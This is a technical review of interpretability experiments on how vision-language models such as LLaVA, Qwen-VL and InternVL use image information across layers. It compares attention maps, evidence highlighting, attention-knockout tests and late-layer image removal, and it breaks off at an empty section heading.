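*Seeing but Not Believing* found that the deeper layers of the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma models it examined gave more attention to image patches containing the evidence than to other patches, whether the answer was right or wrong. If this attention showed that the evidence decided the answer, it should be much weaker when the answer is wrong. In one case, the model attended to the right region but answered "nano receiver", probably because that phrase often appears with the brand name "logitech" in training data.

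Zeng and colleagues found the same in their four models, through to the last layer. Attention to the evidence was slightly lower for wrong answers, mostly in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports a larger difference on POPE, but for attention between image tokens. Regions relevant to the question accounted for 13.1% of the links traced between those tokens when the answer was right and 4.2% when it was wrong. These links cannot depend on the question in a model that receives the image first. Larger objects also cover more patches and are usually easier to recognise, which could explain at least part of the difference.

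*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B's last-layer attention to an Audi logo with five circles instead of four. The attention covered all five circles, but the model answered "4". The paper describes these weights as the answer token's attention to the image, which leaves unclear which position they come from. They helped predict the answer only if they come from the position before the "4". In that case, the last layer attended to the right evidence, yet the model gave an answer that matches the familiar logo. If they come from the position of the "4" itself, they helped predict what followed the answer.

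However, a wrong answer does not prove that the model ignored the region. In an example from *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025), BLIP-2 read "moma" as "ama", an error that clearly came from looking at the right part of the picture.

They also measured the ratio of attention on the box around the answer to attention on other boxes of the same size, using TextVQA. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models, and similar for right and wrong answers. They then gave the models an enlarged crop of the box along with the original image. For answers that occupied less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0%. The model had often attended to the right place but couldn't make out the letters.

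The same attention map can appear whether the model reads the region correctly, misreads it, or reads it but still gives an answer favoured by its training on text. Late attention may also fall on a region whose content reached the text tokens in much earlier layers. *ViCA* (2026) reports that 99.5% of average performance remained when text tokens had access to the image in only eight layers, the last of which was layer 14.

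### What highlighting the region proves

If late attention finds evidence that the model fails to use, making that evidence more prominent should improve the answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* applies this idea with a method called Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which averages the attention maps of the best layers, removes isolated outliers and smooths the result. VEA then multiplies the brightness of each pixel by $0.5 + 0.5e$, where $e$ is the pixel's score on the smoothed map, so a pixel with a score of 1 is unchanged and one with a score of 0 loses half its brightness. The model then answers the question again from the altered image.

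Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with about 2.2 points for VAR, which uses the last layer. This suggests that the maps contain useful information about where the evidence is, and that the best layers contain more of this information than the last layer.

Three features of the experiment make the gains harder to interpret. Extracting attention from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so the researchers gave them images highlighted with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention. These models' gains, including the largest of all (11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B), are therefore not evidence of where their own attention fell. The VEA prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region, which could improve exact matches by itself. Finally,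 the last layer of Gemma-3-4B located the evidence hardly better than chance, but highlighting based on it still raised the word-overlap score (F1) by 5.9 points and exact matches by 1.3 points, so accurate localisation probably does not explain the whole improvement.

Zeng and colleagues tested the region's importance more cleanly by enlarging the true evidence to 1.5 times its font size on 1,000 rendered pages and leaving the prompt unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Of all the answers, 21.9% changed from wrong to right, 5.5% changed from right to wrong, and 46.6% were wrong both times. They then used attention from the second half of the model's layers to choose what to enlarge. F1 on HotpotQA rose from 39.7 to 46.9, compared with 41.8 when they enlarged random patches. The attention maps therefore helped to find the relevant words.

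Zeng and colleagues also tried VEA on rendered pages, using the second half of the layers instead of each model's best ones. The results were mixed. With InternVL3.5-8B, the brightness version cut F1 on one multi-page benchmark from 24.0 to 7.1. They attribute such losses to the surrounding text, which has to stay readable for these questions.

Highlighting changes the image and therefore the input to every layer. When it works, the improvement shows that the answer responds to a clearer version of the region, but not that late attention carried the region's content to the answer in the original run. If heavy attention had meant that the model was already making full use of the words, enlarging them should have helped much less than it did.

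## What happens when attention to the image is blocked layer by layer

Attention knockout cuts chosen attention links in chosen layers and, unlike highlighting, leaves the photograph and the question unchanged. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to trace how text-only language models recall facts. Researchers have since used it to track how image information reaches the answer in vision-language models.

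### How to cut a link

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the colon at the last position needs to attend to the photograph in layers 16–24 of a 40-layer model. In each of those layers, and in every head, the researcher sets the colon's scores for all image tokens to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. The softmax then spreads the freed weight over the remaining tokens. If $B$ is the set of blocked positions, the new weight on any other position $j$ is:

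$$w'_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in B} w_{ik}}$$

This formula is exact in the first blocked layer. In later layers the scores themselves differ, because the hidden states have already changed.

In the invented table of the first section, head 1 gave the two image tokens 0.60, "colour" 0.10, "car" 0.20 and the colon 0.10. Blocking the image changes the last three weights to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so the colon position also takes in 2.5 times as much from each remaining token. Blocking "colour" and "car" instead would raise the image's weight from 0.60 to 0.86. Any change in the answer is the net effect of removing the blocked tokens and increasing the weight on the rest.

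Zhang and colleagues measured the effect as the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. If $p_1$ is the probability in a normal run and $p_2$ is the probability after blocking, the change is $100 \times (p_2 - p_1)/p_1$ percent. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.85 to 0.60, the change is −29%, although "red" is still the most probable answer. Accuracy would not change in this case, so it is hard to compare these results with those of studies that count correct answers.

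The researcher also has to decide how many neighbouring layers to block at once. Zhang and colleagues used a window of nine layers centred on each layer in turn, so the value they plot at layer 20 comes from blocking layers 16–24. They also tried other widths on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, using questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" When they blocked the last position's attention to the question in a single layer, the probability of the answer never fell by more than about 2%. With nine layers it fell by up to about 30%, and with 15 layers by well over 50%.

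Nine separate losses of 2% would add up to only 18%. The larger joint loss suggests that neighbouring layers can substitute for one another, so that information blocked at layer 19 crosses at layer 20. Blocking a narrow window of layers can therefore miss an important transfer, but a wide window makes it harder to tell where the transfer happens. With the widest windows, two transfers that Zhang and colleagues could otherwise tell apart appeared as one.

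Of these tests, only the single-layer version isolates the last layer. Blocking attention to the question or to the image at layer 40 alone changed the answer's probability by at most 2%. But the same was true of every other layer, so this doesn't show that the last layer matters less than the rest.

### From the image to the question, and then to the answer

Zhang and colleagues used six types of question from GQA, a benchmark of compositional questions about photographs. These types included choices between two attributes, categories or relations, comparisons of two objects, logical yes/no questions, and questions about where something is in the picture. Each type had 570 to 1,000 questions, and the analysis used only those the model answered correctly. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, with layers numbered from 0.

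| Blocked links | Where the probability fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| From the image to the question tokens | Around layers 0–4 | About 60% on average over the six types |
| From the image to the question tokens | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average in four types, less in comparisons and logical questions |
| From the question to the last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for choices between attributes, less in the other types |
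| From the image to the last position | No clear location | Negligible, except for a slight fall in questions about location |

Blocking the last position's attention to itself also made almost no difference. The results suggest that image information passes first to the question tokens and then from them to the last position.

To find out what information the question tokens take up at each stage, Zhang and colleagues divided the patches into those that contained the objects the question asked about and the rest. Blocking the question's attention to the other patches caused most of the early fall, while blocking its attention to the object patches caused most of the fall around layer 10. They concluded that the question tokens first take up general information about the whole image, then the details needed to answer the question. The pattern remained when they left out the patches with unusually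 large vectors, about 3 of 576 per image, which earlier work had linked to global image information.

The paper's summary places the last step, the transfer from the question to the last position, in the "higher" layers, while its results and conclusion place it in the middle layers. This difference matters for interpreting final-layer attention, because the measurements indicate that the transfer is largely over before the end of the network.

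Zhang and colleagues found the same order of events in three other LLaVA models and on two sets of questions that need outside knowledge, though the effects varied in size. Blocking the question's attention to the image lowered the probability for attribute choices by at most roughly 20% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with roughly 70% in the 13B version. The researchers also replaced the photograph with written descriptions of its contents and ran the original language model without images. Information then passed directly from the descriptions to the last position, in the lower layers. The indirect route through the question tokens therefore applies to images in these models, but not to every long stretch of context.

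### Whether the early loss is a loss of information

*VisiPruner* disputes the first of these stages. It argues that blocking the image in the earliest layers harms the model by disturbing the distribution of attention, regardless of what the image tokens contain. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking attention from text to image in layers 1–2 of 32 lowered accuracy on GQA from 61.95% to 57.41%. *VisiPruner* then kept the text's total attention to the image but directed all of it to one randomly chosen image token. Accuracy was 61.98%, even though the text could take in the content of only one patch in those layers. Over layers 1–7, accuracy was 57.18% with attention blocked and 61.51% with it directed to one token.

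Most of the drop in score came from layer 1. Blocking attention to the image in that layer alone lowered the average score across four benchmarks and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2–7 lowered the average only to 72.1. *VisiPruner* attributes this to a sharp difference between the value vectors of image and text tokens in the first layer, which prevents text from replacing the image as an attention sink there.

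This fits where the early fall occurs in Zhang and colleagues' results. With a window of nine layers, only the windows centred on layers 0–4 include the first layer, so the fall there may be largely due to disturbing that one layer. The merging test doesn't rule out some early transfer of general information, because accuracy can stay the same while probabilities change, and because *VisiPruner* ran the test on the 7B model, where the early fall was smaller to begin with.

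The evidence for the later transfer is stronger, and the content of the image tokens does matter there. In layers 9–15, blocking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention cut accuracy on GQA from 61.95% to 54.09%, while blocking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93%. Moving all the attention to one image token in the middle layers lowered accuracy to 49.42%, compared with 51.73% for ordinary blocking.

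### Descriptions written without a view of the image

A model that writes a description has more chances to attend to the image, since each new word becomes the last position in turn. Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, to describe 80 photographs and blocked different groups of tokens from attending to the image. They had GPT-4 list the objects in the normal and altered descriptions and compared the lists with an F1 score. If the normal description mentions a pigeon, a bagel and a spoon, and the altered one mentions only a pigeon, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. Because GPT-4 did not always match objects consistently, even nearly unchanged descriptions scored only about 0.8.

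When the generated words could not attend to the image at any layer, F1 was 0.4. Information about the photograph could reach them only through the tokens of the request "describe the image". The descriptions kept the main objects but lost many details. In one case the model still described a person in sunglasses outdoors, but called a white cap black and left out the smartphone and the military uniform.

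When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the request tokens instead, F1 fell to zero, even though the generated words could still attend to the image. They take this as proof that the request tokens hold an essential summary of the picture. The replies also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model may have failed to detect that there was a picture at all, rather than lost some of its content. They were apologies for being unable to describe images, repeated over and over in one case.

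In a further test, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 when access to the image was restricted to layers 20–40, even if the restriction applied to both the request and the generated words. Blocking access from layer 40 onwards, the second half of the network, also changed little. So the essential transfer took place in layers 20–40, and this large model did not need access to the image in its early layers. That is hard to reconcile with an indispensable early stage or a need for image tokens as attention sinks in layer 1, but both may be specific to LLaVA. Kaduri and colleagues found that most of the transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B took place in layers 4–20 of 32.

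They also tested how much image information the request tokens retain. After processing "describe the image", the model answered yes/no questions from the MME benchmark using only the stored states of the request tokens, or those states plus the 5% of image tokens with the most attention at each layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give about 50.

| Type of question | Whole image | Request tokens only | Request tokens and 5% of image tokens |
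|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 83.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Celebrity | 83.2 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
| Count | 81.7 | 46.7 | 85.0 |
| Colour | 86.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 |

The request tokens held the kind of scene and often the identity of a famous person, but no usable information about colours or numbers. A request to describe the image doesn't single out the colour of one particular car. A question about that colour might lead the model to store it in the question tokens, which would explain why the text-mediated route carried so much more of the answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

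### A direct path from the object to the last position

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the last position reads some of the answer directly from the image. They wrote 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" for LLaVA-1.5-7B and began the reply with "It is a", so that the next token had to name the object. They then blocked the last position's attention either to the patches showing the object and those next to them, or to the rest of the image. The table gives the proportion of performance that remained, where 1.00 means no loss.

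| Blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and neighbouring patches | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other patches | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The object patches mattered most in layers 15–24 and still mattered in layers 21–31. With 100 questions, the difference between 0.82 and 0.89 is only a few answers. The two windows also share layers 21–24, so the loss in the late window could have come entirely from those four layers.

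This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found almost no direct flow from the image to the last position. Differences between the questions probably explain part of the discrepancy. "Wood or metal?" contains the answer, so image information supporting "wood" can collect at that token, whereas "What is on the bed?" has no token for the answer "cat". Zhang and colleagues did see a slight direct flow for location questions, which also leave the answer open, but they saw none for comparison questions, which leave it open too.

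The two results also overlap more than their summaries suggest. In a separate test, Neo and colleagues replaced the object patches and their neighbours with an average vector before they entered the language model, which made 87% of previously correct answers wrong. Blocking the last position from attending directly to the same patches in every layer made only 33% wrong. For most answers that depended on the object, information about it could therefore reach the last position by another path. That path might run through the question, other patches, or the words "It is", which could still attend to the object and pass on information about it.

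LLaVA-1.5 thus seems to use both routes. Kaduri and colleagues came to a similar view of InternVL2-76B, that it stores general content in the request tokens and reads fine detail directly from the image. The balance between the two routes probably changes with the wording of the question, so the same share of last-layer attention on the image may mean different things for different questions.

### Exchange among the image tokens

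Image tokens can also attend to one another. In *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, Yin, Si and Wang argue that this exchange becomes dominant once the image has passed most of its information to the instruction (their term for the user's text). They first used the saliency score from the label-word study, which multiplies attention by its gradient. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, links from image to instruction scored higher in layers 1–3, and links among image tokens scored higher in layers 8–16. They call the first range shallow and the second deeper, but the model has 32 layers, so even layers 8–16 are in its first half.

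Yin and colleagues' blocking test also follows the label-word study. Blocking attention between the instruction and the image in the first five layers considerably changed the model's answers and its five most probable tokens. Doing the same in the last five layers had much less effect, as did a control that blocked attention between random tokens and the image. The first five layers include layer 1, so *VisiPruner*'s objection applies here too. Yin and colleagues also set the attention weights themselves to zero and do not mention rescaling. If they did not rescale, the blocked positions also received a smaller attention output overall, which could itself have disrupted the model.

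To compare the two kinds of link directly, they blocked each in turn in LLaVA-1.5-13B and measured how far the prediction moved:

$$D_\ell = \log\left(\frac{E_{vv,\ell}}{E_{vt,\ell}}\right)$$

$E_{vv,\ell}$ is the change after blocking links among image tokens at layer $\ell$, and $E_{vt,\ell}$ is the change after blocking links from image to instruction. $D_\ell$, the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, was about −0.5 in the shallow layers and approached 1.2 in the deeper ones. If the logarithm is natural, a value of 1.2 means that blocking links among image tokens had about 3.3 times the effect of blocking links from image to instruction.

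Because $D_\ell$ is a ratio, it doesn't show how large either change is. Changes of 0.033 and 0.01 give the same $D_\ell$ as changes of 0.33 and 0.1, so $D_\ell$ can be high in deep layers even when both kinds of link have almost stopped mattering. Information exchanged between image tokens can affect the answer only if it reaches a text position in a later layer, so exchanges at the last layer have no effect on the answer.

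### Taking the image away for the rest of the network

Removal tests let the model process the image normally up to some layer and then drop all image tokens, so that later positions can no longer attend to them. *VisiPruner* compared this with skipping the visual processing in only one layer. The table gives accuracy on GQA for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
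| None | 61.95 |
| Skip layer 20 only | 61.66 |
| Drop the image from layer 20 onwards | 59.13 |
| Skip layer 26 only | 61.40 |
| Drop the image from layer 26 onwards | 61.91 |

Skipping layer 20 alone has little effect because later layers make up for it, but the model still needs the image somewhere after that point. By layer 26, it hardly needs the image at all. Skipping layer 26 alone did more harm than dropping the image from that layer onward. *VisiPruner* suggests that visual information has become noise or redundant by then. Another possible reason is that the layers after 26 receive image tokens that have missed an update.

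Dropping the image from layer 26 onwards sets the last layer's image attention share to exactly zero. *When Language Overrules* measured a share of 28.4% in layers 31–32 of the same model, though on other questions. The model's accuracy on this benchmark fell by only 0.04 points, and its answers still depended on what the first 25 layers had taken from the image, even though a share of zero would normally suggest that the model ignored the photograph.

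GQA questions have short answers. *VisiPruner* also tested MM-Vet, where answers are longer. Removing the image from layers 26–32 only while the model generated its reply changed the score from 31.2 to 31.1. Removing it from all layers during generation lowered the score to 26.1, so the model did use the image while generating its reply, but not measurably in the last seven layers.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HiDrop*, repeated the removal test on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found almost no loss of accuracy when they removed the image beyond layer 24. Accuracy was slightly below normal when they removed it at layer 25 and normal when they removed it at layer 26. The two papers share several authors and use the same model, so this is a consistency check more than independent confirmation. Wu and colleagues then trained a version that receives the image only at layer 9, thins it out to an average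 of 64 tokens and discards the rest at layer 25. It kept 98.3% of the original's average performance on 11 benchmarks. This result shows what a model can learn to do with limited access to the image, which may differ from what the original model does.

In an independent test, Zhang and colleagues removed the image from the last 20 of the 40 layers in LLaVA-1.6-13B. Accuracy on their six types of question did not fall, and inference took about 40% less time. By comparison, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B lost almost three points without the image from layer 20 of 32 onward. The questions may explain some of this gap, because Zhang and colleagues chose types that LLaVA models usually answer correctly.

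*PlaM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining the parameters of two models, reports the broadest removal test. The test blocked attention to the image from layer $k$ through the last layer, for every possible $k$, in five models: LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers), Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36) and 7B (28), and Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B (36 each). On benchmarks ranging from object recognition to college-level questions, scores rose only slightly when the first few layers had access to the image, then steeply as the middle layers gained access. Access in the late layers added little or, in some cases, slightly lowered the score.

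To address this late plateau, PlaM mixes attention parameters from the original language model into the late layers, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the MMStar benchmark from 33.77% to 35.29%. The paper illustrates the gain with one attention head at layer 31 of LLaVA. Before the change, the head's attention is scattered and the model misreads a clock. Afterwards, the attention falls on the clock hands and the answer is right. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better visual grounding, but their own removal test makes that doubtful, because the unmodified model scored about as well when its late layers had no access to the image. The sharper attention may have accompanied the correct answer without causing it.

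### Detours, and the models behind the results

A model may use a link in the normal run even if blocking that link changes nothing. The results of Neo and colleagues give a rough measure of this. Blocking the object patches separately in layers 1–10, 11–20 and 21–31 lowered the score by 0, 10 and 11 points, a total of 21, while blocking them in all layers at once lowered it by 33. The additional 12 points come from answers that survived each separate block, presumably because the last position could still attend to the object patches in the unblocked layers. For the rest of the image, the separate losses add up to 17 points and the joint loss was 18, so there is little sign that other layers compensated in the same way.

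When the image tokens are removed from layer 26 through the last layer, no later layer can get from them what an earlier layer missed. But the text tokens can still supply a copy of the same information, and the last position, which now attends only to text, may draw on that copy more than it did before. The removal tests therefore show that late access to the image was unnecessary for these tasks. They don't show whether the late layers used the image when it was available, or whether late attention to the text was needed.

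A benchmark score can also stay the same while individual answers change. Blocking attention to the image in the late layers might correct some answers and spoil as many others. A few kinds of question might depend heavily on late-layer attention to the image without changing the average. Step-by-step answers also place different demands on a model than single-word answers do.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how far each finding extends.

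| Finding | Models |
|---|---|
| The last position receives image information through text tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, InternVL2-76B |
| The last position reads object patches directly in middle-to-late layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Phi-3 |
| Exchange among image tokens outweighs transfer to text after the shallow layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B |
| Performance changes little without late access to the image | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-13B, InternVL2-76B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B |

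Only the last finding covers models from 2025, and PlaM is its only evidence for those models. *VisiPruner* applied its full method to InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on GQA fell from 63.6% to 58.8% and from 62.4% to 62.2%, respectively. That method also removes some image tokens in the middle layers and alters attention in the shallow ones, so neither figure isolates the effect of the late layers. PlaM's test cannot show whether Qwen3-VL passes image information through its question tokens as LLaVA does, because it blocks the image from all text positions at once.

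## When late access to the image still matters

Most of the removal tests in the previous section used questions with short answers, so they don't show what happens when a model writes a longer reply. In a longer reply, the model can attend to the image late in depth, such as at layer 30 of 32, or late in the answer, such as while writing its fortieth word. Every word passes through all the layers, so a model could stop needing the image in its late layers and still need it in earlier layers to write late words.

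Osaka and colleagues blocked attention to the image either from a chosen layer onwards or, separately, from a chosen token of the reply onwards. They kept everything the model had already computed. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, numbered from 0. They repeated some tests on InternVL3-14B, which has 48 layers.

### Short answers need the image while the model reads the question

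The first two tasks involved counting. One used drawn scenes of six or seven coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many blue objects are there in the image?" The other used TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs. In both, the model gave only its final answer.

Osaka and colleagues blocked three groups of positions in turn: the question tokens, the template tokens after the question (which include the last position), and the answer tokens. Blocking the question tokens lowered accuracy on the drawn scenes if the blocking began before about layer 44, and on TallyQA if it began before about layer 24. Starting later had no observed effect. Blocking either of the other two groups made no difference at any layer, and blocking both together did not lower accuracy either.

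On the drawn scenes, the question tokens still needed access to the image about two thirds of the way through the network. The last position did not need direct access at any depth, even though the answers depended on the picture. The text-mediated route that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA therefore seems to carry these answers in a newer model too.

### Step-by-step answers need it for longer

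The results changed when the prompt asked the model to reason in at most 120 words before answering. On 50 drawn scenes, blocking the image from the start of the reply lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on how the researchers batched the computation. The drop was about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 tokens as when it began after the first token, and it was small when the block began after 64. On TallyQA, the drop had already faded when the block began at token 32.

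In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking access to the image only in layers 40–63 throughout the reply reduced performance about as much as blocking it in all 64 layers. This is good evidence that later layers can depend on the image. By contrast, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored almost the same on longer answers when *VisiPruner* removed the image from its last seven layers during the reply. The results may be compatible, because the block began about 60% of the way through Qwen2.5-VL and almost 80% of the way through LLaVA. Neither experiment tested the last layer on its own.

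The instruction to reason does not explain the loss by itself, because blocking the image caused no observed loss when Osaka and colleagues kept that instruction but forced the reply to open with "Answer:". The forced and unforced replies still differ in length and content, so the comparison does not isolate reasoning. On TallyQA, the longer replies were no more accurate than direct answers, even with full access to the image.

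For some step-by-step answers, blocking the image during the reply had little effect, provided that the question tokens could attend to it. These were answers to GQA questions about the colour of a single object, such as the rope a skier is holding. One colour may be easier to store in the question tokens than the colours of several objects, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

### After the model has written the colours down

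When the prompt listed every object's colour, shape and location, but not the count, blocking the image no longer lowered accuracy on the drawn scenes. Blocking it still lowered accuracy when the list left out the colours, or when the prompt contained unrelated text of the same length instead.

Osaka and colleagues then examined whether the model's own words have a similar effect. They first asked which quarter of a scene contained, for example, the only red triangle, and supplied the correct reply, "lower right". They then asked how many blue objects were in that quarter. The first reply does not give the colours of the two other objects there, so the model has to find them.

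For each response, the researchers started the block either just before the model named the first of those colours or once it had written enough to determine the count. The earlier block lowered the score by 16.7 points, and the later one did not lower it. When the question tokens also had no access to the image, the earlier block lowered the score by 29.0 points and the later one by 1.4.

Blocking might lower accuracy simply by disrupting the model, so they also changed the content of the image tokens. At every layer, they replaced the image tokens' keys and values with those from a recoloured copy of the scene in which the correct count was different, and left all the text states unchanged. Before the model named the colours, this swap moved its answers towards the count in the copy. Once the model had written enough, the swap no longer had this effect. When the copy instead had an object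 recoloured in another quarter, the swap lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so swapping itself did little damage.

By the time the model writes "Answer: 1", the text it has already written may contain all the information required for that answer. Its attention at that step could fall entirely on text, even though it got the colours from the picture a few dozen words earlier. Both the reply and the question tokens can therefore hold image information.

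The written words are not all that matters, however. In another test, the model reprocessed the first 64 tokens of a reply, with or without image access for the question tokens. The image was then blocked from token 65 onward. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 scenes.

| Question tokens' access when the model wrote the 64 tokens | Their access in the replay | Image available after token 64 | Image blocked after token 64 | Loss |
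|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| Allowed | Blocked | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Blocked | Allowed | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69 | 33 | 36 |

The first two rows have identical opening words, as do the last two. In each pair, the model lost more when its question tokens had no access to the image. The hidden states behind the words therefore affect how much the model still depends on the image. The loss of 36 points partly reflects one recurring mistake, since 43 of the 67 wrong answers under that block stated that only the object from the first question was present. An accuracy of 33% is also about what a model would get by giving the same count every time.

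Osaka and colleagues caution that the model may stop needing the image for reasons other than naming the colours. By that point it may already have settled on an answer, and it has also had more time to use the picture. Their rule for choosing the two points relied on the true colours, and no independent annotator checked it. They ran the tests before and after naming only on Qwen2.5-VL-32B with drawn scenes. InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast between short and step-by-step answers on the drawn scenes, but the question tokens' access to the image affected the loss only when the block started at the beginning of the reply.

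### Longer outputs and deeper layers

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) compared short and long outputs for the same images. They dropped all image tokens after a chosen layer in models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. The models chose an option letter, gave the letter with the answer text, or wrote a caption.

Removing the image tokens early did the least harm when the models answered with only an option letter. Accuracy fell much more when they also had to reproduce the answer's text. Captions came close to normal only when the models kept the image tokens into the later part of the network. Kaduri and colleagues, by contrast, found that descriptions changed little when they blocked the image from layer 40 of 80 onwards. They compared lists of objects, whereas Ghosh and colleagues measured similarity of meaning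 and overlap in wording. A caption can mention the same objects and still lose details or change its phrasing, so the different measures may explain part of the gap between the results.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether late layers need further processing of the image tokens or only access to them. They combined image-token states from an earlier layer with text states from a later layer and let the model continue from there. The captions kept nearly the same meaning even when the layers were far apart. When they used earlier text states instead, the captions changed more as the gap grew. Late layers may therefore need the image tokens but not the updates made to them in the layers between. If so, a late layer that attends to the image may be picking up content that was available much earlier.

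Written reasoning did not make up for the missing image. Ghosh and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images. The models either answered directly or first wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning. When the image tokens were removed early, direct answers scored higher than answers that followed written reasoning. The caption changed most and the summary least. These changes were measured against the unaltered model's text, so a different but equally correct explanation would count as a loss. Worse explanations did not always lead to a wrong final answer.

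Training can reduce the number of layers in which a model needs the image. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce the full model's outputs without image tokens in the later layers. Captions recovered well unless the tokens were removed from a very early layer onward, but answers to open questions about charts recovered much less. Reading exact values from a chart seems to need more visual processing than describing the general content of a photograph, though the chart score also gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

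### Attention peaks at the words that need the image

If only some words in a reply depend on the image, attention at those words should be more informative than attention averaged over the whole reply. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tested this by pairing photographs of fruit with unrelated maths puzzles and having models name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in a single reply. They used two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family.

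For each generated token, the measure was attention to each part of the input, averaged over all layers and heads, minus the usual attention to that part. Attention to the image peaked when the model generated the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it generated the solution. The order of the peaks reversed when the model had to solve the puzzle first. With two questions about a chart, attention to the image peaked at both answers.

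Subtracting the usual level of attention was important because changes from word to word were more informative than the raw level. In one example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave about 0.3 of its attention to the first token of the input, which has no useful content. Blocking attention to that token throughout the reply raised the model's fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%.

Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image at particular words, in all layers, either from the position producing the current token or from every position after the image. The table gives the percentage of fruit named correctly.

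| Blocked positions and moment | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Current position, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| All later positions, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| All later positions, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image at "The fruit in the image is" did not lower scores, but blocking it at the next word lowered them by 19 to 59 points. In the two 7B models, blocking it at all later positions lowered scores by about 18 points more than blocking it at the current position alone. When only the current position was blocked, other text tokens probably supplied some of the image information.

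The remaining accuracy does not mean that the models could still see the fruit. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed "apple" or "banana", which was sometimes right. The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves a few words later. The smallest model often named the fruit with a noun from the puzzle, such as "money".

These models needed direct access to the image at the word that gave the answer, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not when it gave short counting answers. The models, tasks and forms of reply all differ, and any of these could explain the different results. Neo and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B takes part of the answer directly from the image when it names an object. Naming may depend more on this direct path than counting does.

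In the 7B versions of both models, the peaks were sharpest in the late layers and sometimes in the middle ones. Attention to the image was higher than usual at the fruit's name in early, middle and late layers alike. This supports using late attention as evidence, since it rose when the answer needed the image. But the blocking experiment covered all layers at once, so it does not show that the late layers' attention caused the correct answers.

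Averaging the image attention share over the whole reply would hide such peaks. If the share is 0.30 at two words and 0.05 at the other 58, the average is only 0.058.

Timing also mattered when Gupta and colleagues increased attention instead of blocking it. They gave the models a photograph and a caption that disagreed about where two objects were, and asked them to report both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3% of cases. Boosting attention to each source when the model began to describe that source's version raised this to 49.8%, while boosting attention to the image throughout the reply lowered it to 8.6%.

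Late attention is most useful for comparing a word that states something visible with other words in the same reply. It is weaker evidence of reliance on the image at a final answer that follows written steps, because the model may already have described the visual evidence in those steps. For one-word answers, the last position may not attend to the image at all if the question tokens supply the information.

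### A possible return to the image near the end

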